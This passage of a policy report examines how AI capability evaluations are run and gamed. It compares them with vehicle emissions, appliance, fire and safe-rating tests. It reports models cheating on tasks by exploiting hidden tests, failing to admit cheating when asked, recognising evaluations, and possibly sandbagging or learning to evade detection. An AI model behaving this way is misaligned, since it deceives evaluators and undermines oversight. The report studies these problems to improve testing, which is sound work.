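| Adding random noise to the weights | Le and colleagues | 0–3% |
| Setting the value t to zero | Le and colleagues | 6–101% |
| Setting t to its normal value | Le and colleagues | 94–101% |
| Training on the tested task | Le and colleagues | 90–103% |

In a further experiment, Le and colleagues added a stronger lock that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Every method they tried failed, and even training recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of its original level when given the password. On another model with this kind of lock, editing the internal activity seemed to recover 89% when the researchers scored only the choice of answer letter, but only 35% when they required coherent text.

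Another study of internal activity supports the same conclusion, but in an easier case. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to give wrong answers, then switched off selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. This recovered more performance than switching off random heads in every comparison, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were trying to answer correctly. However, Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from a prompted model recovered almost no performance in a model trained to underperform. Success on prompted models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other models.

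These experiments seriously weaken any claim of adequate effort that rests on prompting alone. Training on the tested task has the best record, so a tester who had the access to do this and didn't should explain why. The evidence is limited, though, because the models with hidden abilities had at most 70 billion parameters, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. They also note that training a reasoning model on another model's demonstrations could disrupt its own reasoning.

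A gain after training doesn't prove that the ability was there before. One model with no hidden ability gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond after training on a single demonstration. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. If the misuse actor could train the model, whether training revealed the ability or taught it matters little for a danger threshold, provided that the gain isn't just an artifact of the test. It matters more if the actor can only send prompts.

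METR suggests trying out an evaluation procedure on a password-locked model. If a team recovers only 40% of a known ability, it has clear evidence that its procedure is too weak. Recovering 95% shows that the procedure can undo that kind of lock, but not how well it would work on another kind.

### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for one model each. It found descriptions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These five may have made an effort, but outsiders had no way to tell.

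Anthropic's disclosures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most varied. They included flexible token limits in cyber tests, prompts revised after the testers analysed failures, and helpful-only versions of the model in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per cyber task. It also mentioned helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting, but didn't specify which evaluations used them. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the number and length of its runs on machine-learning research tasks.

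The comparison covers models from 2025, and practice may have changed since. It records which techniques developers reported, but readers need more than that to judge whether the developers did enough. Two developers could both report "prompt engineering" when one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month. Developers would help readers by also reporting how many hours the work took, how much each change raised the score on the tuning set, and whether the score was still rising at the end.

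### When to stop

Under METR's basic test, elicitation effort is adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score. GPT-5.6 Sol's original setup for ARC-AGI-3 would have failed this test, since two existing features tripled its score on the public games. The original testers can't fully judge whether another team would succeed. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve it.

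The rule about the five most important causes of failure is easier to apply, but it can end the work while the score is still improving. It does more to limit the time and money spent on the evaluation than to show that the model can't score higher. METR wanted a small team to be able to carry out its whole protocol in about a month, with a budget of a few million dollars.

Testers could instead stop when further effort no longer raises the score. This works if improvement is gradual, but Le and colleagues found a case where it wasn't. As they moved one small model's internal value from its locked level toward the normal one, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then rose sharply. A tester who stopped during the flat stretch would have concluded that the method didn't work. The testers in Taylor's experiment could likewise have spent weeks writing prompts with little improvement,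 when one demonstration was enough. A score that has levelled off is better evidence if the testers have tried several different kinds of method.

METR also has a statistical rule for claims that a model stays below a threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers either treat the model as above it or rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below it. They have to correct for these repeated checks, because each one is another chance to get a low score by luck. The rule accounts only for chance and can't make up for a bad scaffold.

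Since nobody can try everything, no method can prove that a model has reached its ceiling. The ceiling also depends on what help is allowed. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute an ability to a model if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the ability. For instance, a prompt may ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. They note that even under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

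Testers can still report that a team with stated skills, access and time did not get past a certain score. Because later users may do better, METR recommends adjusting the measured score upward before comparing it with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. A developer that plans to publish the weights, for example, has to allow for any further training others may do. METR gives no fixed figure, but the developer can later check its estimate against the performance people get from the model.

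## Protecting the test from models and developers that adapt to it

Even a thorough evaluation can give a misleading score if developers or models have adapted to it. Fixed, published conditions increase this risk because everyone knows the test in advance. A developer can tune a model to the conditions, or enter many versions and publish the best result. A model can exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. It can also recognise the test and behave differently, much as some vehicles did during emissions tests.

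### Entering many versions and publishing the best

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

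A lead of 100 points means that people should prefer A's answer 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several private versions on the real site and again found large gains, even with only a few versions. Entering several copies of the same model could be enough to gain an advantage.

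Testing ten versions of a model and reporting the best score inflates the result in the same way as trying ten prompts and reporting the best. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 65 points between the versions' scores. If the versions are identical, the whole gain is luck and would disappear on a fresh test. If they differ, part of the gain may be real, but customers benefit only if the developer releases the winning version.

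Arena votes measure which answers people like, so the figure of 100 points may not apply to a test with right answers. But developers can inflate any noisy score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Minimum token budgets or standard prompts wouldn't prevent this, since every version could comply with them. A rule would have to limit the number of versions a developer can enter or require developers to publish all the results.

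### How to count a run in which the model cheated

METR (2026) defines cheating, for its own tasks, as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. AISI looked for similar behaviour in its cyber evaluations and reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat. The Decoder gives the cheating rates for five models: Claude Mythos Preview (7.8% of runs), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.4 (14.1%, or 67 of 475 runs). The GPT-5.4 figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

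Cheating matters most when it happens on the tasks that determine the final result. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

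| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

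The model, its settings and its transcripts were the same in all three rows, yet the longest horizon is more than twenty times the shortest. The rule for counting attempts that involve cheating is therefore a test condition too. A regulation that specified the prompt, scaffold and token budget but not this rule would still allow results that differ this widely.

The horizon is so sensitive because METR gets it from a curve of success rates against the logarithm of task length. In a simplified case with two groups of tasks, a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and, when cheating counts as failure, on 40% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 8.5 hours. If counting the cheating as success raises the second figure to 60%, the curve crosses 50% at about 50 hours, which is about six times as long and far beyond the longest task in the test.

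None of the three methods is clearly right. Suppose that in ten runs a model has four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheated. Counting the cheating as failure gives 40%, counting it as success gives 70%, and leaving those runs out gives 57%. If the model had made an honest attempt every time, its score would have been between 40% and 70%, but the data don't show where. Leaving runs out is also risky if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard, because the remaining runs are then weighted toward easier tasks. When METR left these runs out, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

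To rank models, testers can choose one way of scoring cheating in advance and apply it to every model. When testers claim that a model stays below a danger threshold, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. In a cyber test, finding the shortcut may itself take some of the skill being tested. It would be safer to report one score with cheating counted as failure and another with it counted as success, then close the loophole and run the task again. The new score will be hard to compare with earlier models' scores unless the testers rerun those models too.

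METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Fixing the prompt would therefore make the cheating rate easier to reproduce, but that rate might not apply to other prompts.

METR had to rely on other evidence to reach a conclusion about Sol. Benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development.

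### What recognition of a test changes

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. It gave no rate for how often Sol recognised a test, and the observation doesn't show whether this changed any result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam gives his judgement, rather than a measurement, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

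When a model can tell it is being tested, the damage is greatest for tests of behaviour, such as whether it follows its restrictions when it could break them without being caught. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching would pass such a test, so a pass would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A model can know that it is taking a capability test and still do its best. If it recognises the test in a share r of runs, and recognition changes its success rate in those runs by d percentage points, its average score changes by r × d percentage points. For example, if a model recognises the test in 40% of runs and its success rate drops by 10 points in those runs, its average score falls by 4 points. If d is zero, recognition does not affect the score, even if the model recognises the test in every run. Recognition can also raise the score, for example if the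 model tries harder or looks for weaknesses in the scoring.

Measuring how often a model recognises tests therefore gives only r. To find d, testers would need to run the same tasks with and without the details that reveal it is a test. They can't find it by comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, because tasks that look artificial may also be easier or harder than the others.

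Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the change that would worry a regulator most. The earlier experiments with hidden abilities don't show how often models do this on their own, because researchers had trained or instructed those models to underperform. To observe unprompted sandbagging, testers would have to find a model underperforming without having trained or told it to, and rule out ordinary under-elicitation. METR and AISI documented models doing the reverse, breaking rules to score higher.

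Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game tasks for very long-term goals. This makes strategic sandbagging less likely in today's models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. But METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers can't determine whether this has happened with a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

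### Keeping the test data secret

The usual protection against tuning is to keep test items private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends considering this to reduce *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test items in training.

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme for testing models on blind data, which their developers haven't seen (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment, with the same data, metrics and scoring for all. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, in which models receive text and images and respond in text.

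| Subject | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The programme is still small. It started with results from one example, an open model released in autumn 2025. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, subjects and datasets over four phases but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

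Blind data makes it much harder to train on the answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from entering many versions of its system. NIST partly addresses this by posting the results of every submitted system with the organisation's name. A company could still advertise its best result, but readers could see the others.

Keeping test items secret makes results harder to reproduce. NIST publishes a plan for each test, so outsiders can read how it works, but they have to rely on NIST to check the items for wrong answers and to repeat the test. The items also stay secret only if nobody who receives them keeps a copy, which is difficult to guarantee when a tester sends questions to a model on a company's servers.

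Developers can still do some tuning when test items are secret, because the format is usually public. The Network warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise a score above what the model would achieve on unseen data. Secrecy also does not prevent a model from recognising a test or exploiting a badly written scoring program.

A blind test can also produce a precise result that may not apply to other data or tasks. With 10,000 independent trials, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

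### Varying the conditions and reading the transcripts

Testers can keep the subject of a test public but change its details, such as by rewording the tasks, altering the practice environment or removing signs that the environment is artificial. They can also change the rules of a known task. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) included a constrained version of a popular public contest in training a small language model quickly. New constraints can make published solutions less useful, but the results are then no longer directly comparable with the contest's.

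Two laboratories that choose different variations will get different scores even if both do everything correctly. If the standard deviation of scores across variations is 4 points, testing one variation adds that much error, while averaging over 16 reduces it to 1 point. Testers can also record the exact variations and release them afterwards so that others can repeat the evaluation, but developers can then train future models on them.

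Reviewing transcripts is particularly useful for detecting cheating, and it doesn't change the test. Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute, since AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Reviewers therefore have to examine the model's actions, such as which files it opened. Its reasoning can still help, and OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning. METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model against what it writes in its reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

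Reviewers can disagree about whether an unusual solution is clever or forbidden, so the review adds its own error. If 67 of 475 runs involve cheating, a reviewer who catches 90% of the cheating and flags 2% of the honest runs by mistake will miss about seven cases of cheating and flag about eight honest runs. To make the result reproducible, testers have to publish their definition of cheating and keep the transcripts so that others can classify the same runs.

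This work also takes time that outside testers may not have. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra but got four, NPR reports.

### Comparing scores with real use

A high test score is more convincing if the model also does well in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

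In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Even METR's lowest estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate, is well above what OpenAI's figures suggest for its agents. According to Naam, part of the gap arises because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

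However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. They cover different tasks and possibly different models, and researchers may give agents only certain kinds of work. Success also varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. The gap between the two sets is good evidence that a time horizon on a benchmark doesn't carry over directly to a company's research, but it can't show whether the cause is tuning, cheating or messier work.

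Real use is the hardest of these checks to reproduce, since the tasks change every month and usually only the developer has the records. A developer can partly solve this by turning a sample of real use into a fixed test. For its GPT-5.6 safety report, OpenAI tested how models handle disallowed content using conversations that represent difficult examples from its products. Prompts like these may be harder for a model to recognise as a test. Outsiders still can't repeat the test without the conversations. OpenAI's own comparisons can also shift, because it compared GPT-5.6 with the latest versions of its earlier models, whose scores may differ slightly from those it published when they launched.

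## What fixed test conditions achieved for vehicles, appliances and building materials

Regulators in other fields have long used tests whose conditions the law fixes in detail. The results determine whether a manufacturer may sell a car, which energy label a vacuum cleaner gets and whether a builder may use a certain kind of insulation. The tests made products much easier to compare, but some results were poor guides to how the products performed in use.

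### Cars on rollers and on the road

A new car model needs official approval before it goes on sale in the European Union, which includes a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that its wheels turn, while the driver follows a *driving cycle*, a prescribed schedule of speeds. The rollers have to resist the wheels as a road would, so testers first measure the force needed to keep the car moving at different speeds. Instruments collect the exhaust gas and measure the pollutants in it.

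A common driving cycle puts every car through the same journey. Without it, a manufacturer that tested on a quiet country road would report lower emissions than one that tested in city traffic, even if the cars were identical. A common cycle also makes emissions limits enforceable, because the authorities can repeat the test and show that a car exceeds the limit.

No single driving cycle covers everything that matters, so the regulations add other tests. UN Regulation 83 (reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) has separate tests for carbon monoxide at idling speed, fuel vapour, cold starts at low temperatures and the durability of the pollution controls.

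For years, the EU used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) to measure vehicles' fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), the European Commission conceded that these figures were no longer adequate and that the information "no longer reflects real world emissions". It replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light-duty vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), whose European cycle has phases at low, medium, high and extra-high speed. According to EU Monitor, the new procedure applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2018, with an extra year for larger vans.

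The WLTP also sets stricter and more detailed test conditions. But no driver can follow a speed schedule exactly, so the rules have to allow some tolerance, which a manufacturer can exploit. Suppose five test conditions each have a tolerance that can move the measured emissions by 2% either way. Random deviations would mostly cancel out, but a manufacturer that chooses the favourable end of all five gets a figure 9.6% lower (0.98^5 ≈ 0.904) without breaking any limit.

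EU regulators knew about this problem and warned in a later regulation that nobody should exploit the test tolerance to change the result. The procedure now corrects the result for deviations from the target speed and changes in the battery's charge. During the changeover, the EU also provided for random tests of manufacturers' declared carbon dioxide values. If a declared value was too low, the Commission could raise the average emissions it attributed to that manufacturer. A vehicle fails if it exceeds the legal limit for a pollutant in any test run, so a manufacturer can't repeat the test and keep the best result.

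The bigger change was the *real driving emissions* test, in which the car carries portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Weather and traffic can't be fixed there, so the rules set ranges instead. For example, the version adopted by the Australian Government (2024) sets a moderate temperature range starting at 0°C and has a separate category for extended conditions. It also requires manufacturers to keep records on matters such as the trip requirements and provide them on request.

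No two trips on a real road are identical, so the road test is less repeatable than the laboratory test on rollers. The EU kept both because the laboratory test is better for comparing cars, while the road test shows whether the laboratory results hold in real driving.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

A laboratory test can fail badly even when testers follow every instruction, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

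According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification. The laboratory readings were therefore correct in showing that the cars met the standard on the rollers, but customers drove them with different settings.

A car in a laboratory test follows a published pattern of speeds and never turns a corner. Software with access to the car's sensors could in principle use either fact to recognise the test. Tighter tolerances would not have prevented this, and a more exact speed schedule might even have made the test easier to recognise.

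People found the problem by measuring emissions outside the official test. DieselNet reports that a 2014 independent analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation cast doubt on how clean the cars were in use. The EPA and California's regulator then demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 what it had done. The notice of violation covered model years back to 2009, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so some of these cars had been on the road for years.

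In response, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). These evaluations work best if manufacturers can't predict them. The Clean Air Act also bans any such "defeat device", so the EPA could act against Volkswagen for installing the software even though the cars had passed the test.

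### Vacuum cleaners with nothing in them

In the vacuum cleaner case, nobody had to cheat. The dispute was over whether the official test measured the right thing.

EU energy labels grade appliances by efficiency. Vacuum cleaners needed one from September 2014, and the Commission's regulation called for testing them with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, had already gone to court in October 2013. It argued that the test put its machines at a disadvantage because a cleaner can lose suction as it fills with dust and use more energy to do the same job.

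Suppose vacuum cleaner A uses 30 units of energy when empty and 40 when partly full, while vacuum cleaner B uses 33 and 35. A label based on the empty test would favour A, but most people would save energy with B. Dyson also argued that manufacturers had no incentive to design machines that kept their suction, because the improvement wouldn't appear on the label.

The Commission had asked Cenelec, a European standards body, to study possible methods, and it defended the empty test as the only one that gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson replied that tests across several laboratories had shown the dust-loaded method to be reproducible as well. The Commission itself accepted a dust-loaded test for the durability of motors, and its labelling regulation called for a review, within five years, of whether testing with a partly loaded receptacle was feasible.

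The courts took five years to settle the case, largely because they disagreed about what Dyson was arguing. The General Court of the European Union (2015) first dismissed the claim, treating it as a complaint that the Commission had used its discretion badly, which would have required a manifest error. In 2017, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that the General Court had misread the claim. Dyson was arguing that the Commission had no power to choose this test, because the directive behind the regulation required labels to inform customers about energy consumption "during use".

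The Court of Justice read those words as meaning actual conditions of use. It held that the directive required the receptacle to contain some dust and the method to be scientifically valid and give customers accurate information. The case then returned to the lower court, the General Court of the European Union, which found in *Dyson v Commission* (2018) that an empty receptacle plainly failed the dust requirement. It therefore didn't decide whether a valid dust-loaded method existed, but said that if there was none, the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive.

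All the information on the label depended on the empty-receptacle method, so the judges couldn't strike out that method alone and annulled the whole regulation. Environmental campaigners warned in EEB's *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018) that significant energy savings were at stake. Dyson then asked for €176 million in compensation and lost, because choosing the unlawful test was not a serious enough breach to justify damages. The Fiji Times quotes the judges' finding that the Commission had not "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion.

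The case shows that writing a test's purpose into law is both useful and risky. Dyson could challenge a convenient but unrealistic method because the law included the words "during use". But the regulation depended so heavily on that method that customers lost the label when the method was struck out. A rule-maker can reduce this risk by providing a fallback method that takes effect if a court strikes out the main one.

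Another possible remedy is a waiver, which lets a manufacturer use a different procedure if the standard one misrepresents its product. This would have solved only part of Dyson's problem. Dyson could have applied for a test that showed how well its machines worked with dust in them, but competitors whose machines did better empty would have had no reason to apply. Because manufacturers have reason to seek a waiver only when the standard test makes their products look unfairly bad, the regulator or a competitor also needs the power to demand a different test when the results are unfairly good.

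### A fire test for materials that burned differently

The fire tests used for building materials ran into trouble when manufacturers introduced a new kind of product.

The best-known US fire test for building materials is the Steiner tunnel. The National Insulation Association's *A Focus on Insulation and Surface-Burning Characteristics* traces it to fires at a Boston nightclub and at hotels in Chicago and Atlanta, where flames spread rapidly and killed more than 650 people in total. Testers line a 25-foot tunnel with a material, apply a flame and calculate a *flame spread rating*. Builders and inspectors could then use the ratings to compare materials.

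Foam plastics caused difficulties because many fire tests in use had been developed for materials that behave quite differently. In 1969, two children died in a house fire. Koscher and Ross (2019) report that an investigation found the house contained foam insulation that its maker had advertised as "non-burning" or "self-extinguishing". The parents sued. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, spent 14 months investigating how the industry described its products' fire performance. It then filed a complaint against 25 manufacturers, their trade association and ASTM, which publishes many of the standard tests.

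The FTC concluded in 1974 that the industry's descriptions were misleading. The 25 companies agreed to stop using terms such as "self-extinguishing" unless they matched how the product behaved in a real fire. The settlement also called for a warning to people who already used the products, according to Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974).

This remedy addressed what companies could claim from a test result and left the tests in use. It also required a disclaimer about flame spread ratings, but such warnings are easy to lose when someone uses a test for another purpose. When the Federal Transit Administration, then under an earlier name, drew up recommended practices on fire safety, a commenter asked it to include the disclaimer. The agency replied that the disclaimer wouldn't affect its planned use of the test. It did act on another objection,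 replacing several standards it had planned to recommend because the body that issued them intended them only for research and development.

Decades later, building codes across the United States still required foam plastics in homes and other buildings to achieve a minimum rating in the tunnel test (Hoff 2013). The codes did not require flame retardants, but manufacturers routinely added them to pass, according to Equipment World's *Researchers call for change to U.S. building codes* (2012). CleanLink reports that a research team led by the fire scientist Vytenis Babrauskas reviewed the literature since the 1970s and concluded that these chemicals were costly, ineffective and harmful to the environment. The team wanted foam insulation exempted from the test. If the team was right, manufacturers were spending money to improve test results without making buildings safer.

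### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fixed test conditions work best when the product stays the same after the test, regulators know roughly how people will use it, and everyone agrees on what to measure. AI models meet these criteria to different degrees.

Copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas cars from the same production line differ slightly. But people always use the weights with other software, and a different scaffold changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can also train the model further, so a regulator can't assume they will use the version it tested.

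AI also changes much faster than these products. The Commission gave itself up to five years to review its vacuum cleaner regulation. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, the length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling every three months or less. A token budget fixed in law for five years would probably be out of date long before its review.

Whether regulators know the range of use depends on the claim they want to test. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions can sample those questions, much as a car regulator can study how people drive. Misuse is different because someone looking for a dangerous ability will search for whatever conditions bring it out.

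Rare events also matter more in a test of dangerous abilities than in an emissions test. If a car exactly meets its emissions limit on 999 trips out of 1,000 and emits 40 times as much on the remaining one, its average emissions are only 3.9% above the limit. But if a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Typical conditions are a sensible basis for an emissions test because the harm comes mostly from the total, but they would be a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do something dangerous.

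AI evaluations differ from these tests most in what they measure. Nitrogen oxides have a mass, and laboratories can check their instruments against a known sample of gas, but there is no such reference sample for reasoning ability. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. A rule can fix the test conditions that testers can measure exactly, such as tokens, time and money, but they would still lack an agreed unit for the result.

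A benchmark score is more like a flame spread rating than a measurement of exhaust gas. The score and the rating each get their meaning from a particular procedure, but people use them as evidence of something broader, such as mathematical ability or fire safety. The foam case suggests that a binding rule for AI should cover what developers claim from a score as well as how they produce it. For example, a developer that ran a test with a small token budget shouldn't be able to advertise the result as proof that the model lacks an ability.

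Like Volkswagen's cars, AI models with evaluation awareness can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, and once investigators knew about it, they could ask the company to explain it. But a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know which cues it responds to. A ban on deliberate defeat devices would still be useful for AI, but it would not cover test recognition that nobody intended.

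Independent researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars outside the official test, and this method applies more directly to AI. Outside testers would need access to the model as customers use it, and to records of how it performs in real work. The comparison would be less exact than with cars, because an AI model's tasks vary more than road trips do, but it could still reveal a gap as large as Volkswagen's.

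Tolerances would also cause trouble in an AI test, probably more than they do with cars. A rule might fix the temperature and the token budget but let developers choose among several acceptable prompts, scaffolds and scoring methods. A developer that wanted to stay below a danger threshold could choose the weakest acceptable option each time. If five choices each lowered the score by 2 points and the effects added up, the total reduction would be 10 points. The same developer would choose the strongest options for a public leaderboard. Regulators know which direction of bias to expect from a car manufacturer, because it nearly always wants a low emissions reading, but an AI regulator first has to work out which result the developer wants.

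## Prescribed effort in safe ratings, security certification and computer benchmarks

An emissions test prescribes what the car does on the rollers, and the testers' ingenuity shouldn't affect the reading. Ingenuity matters much more in testing whether a burglar could open a safe, or how fast a computer runs after careful tuning. The people who write these tests have had to decide how hard the testers should try.

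### Safes rated in minutes

UL 687, a US standard for burglary-resistant safes, has classes with names like TL-15 and TXTL-60X6. The letters show the means of attack, with TL for tools, TRTL for torches and tools, and TXTL for torches, tools and explosives. The number that follows is the length of the attack in minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) has some classes for attacks on the door and front face and others, marked X6, for attacks on the door and body.

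The minutes in a TL rating are *net working time*. The clock runs only while testers are attacking the safe with a tool, and it stops when they replace a broken drill bit, according to *Truth About TL Ratings*, a guide from the vendor Dean Safe. The testers' tools include carbide drills, cutting wheels and power saws. For a TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes to reach the inside, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* from the manufacturer American Security. If testers drill for 9 minutes, spend 20 minutes changing bits and cut for another 6, they have used the 15 minutes of a TL-15 test, although 35 minutes have passed. A token budget has the same advantage over a time limit in AI tests, because a slow server doesn't use up tokens.

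A safe rating therefore specifies the time and tools used in the test. A buyer who sees "TL-30" knows that the safe withstood half an hour of work with a known set of tools, and has no reason to think that nobody could ever open it. McFadyen and colleagues found that reports of an AI model failing a task often lack comparable information about the effort made.

A TL-15 rating also covers only attacks on the safe's door, so it is no evidence of how well the safe would withstand a burglar who cuts through the side. Similarly, an AI model that resisted every prompt tested may still not resist further training.

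A different standard, UL 1037, covers gun safes. Its only test used to be a five-minute attack with common hand tools. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) describes the three levels that replaced this test in 2016.

| Attack level | Testers | Time | Tools | Opening the testers try to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 5 minutes | Common hand tools, such as drills and hammers | Not specified in the summary |
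| Two | 2 | 10 minutes | More aggressive, such as carbide drills and pressure devices | 6 square inches |
| Three | 2 | 10 minutes | More aggressive again | 2 square inches |

Testers get no more time at level three than at level two, but level three is harder to pass because they have better tools and a smaller hole counts as a success. A rule that set only the time limit would leave out both differences, just as a rule for AI evaluations that set only the token budget would leave out the quality of the scaffold.

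Level two also requires the container to weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring hardware, according to the clause reproduced by Intertek, another testing company. Ten minutes of resistance would offer little protection if burglars could carry the safe home and work on it for a week. Similarly, when a developer publishes a model's weights, people who want to misuse it can keep a copy and work on it at length, so a rating based on limited time or attempts no longer describes their situation.

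### Scoring what an attack would take

The *Common Criteria* are an international framework for certifying the security of computer products. Evaluators look for weaknesses in a product and test whether they can exploit them. The required effort depends on the level of assurance claimed, from VAN.1 to VAN.5. At VAN.1, evaluators search public information for known weaknesses. At VAN.4 and VAN.5, they examine the design documents methodically and take the role of a stronger attacker.

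When an attack works, the evaluators score how much it would require of an attacker. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points for five factors, shown here with some of the values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 7 for up to two months, 19 for over six months |
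| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
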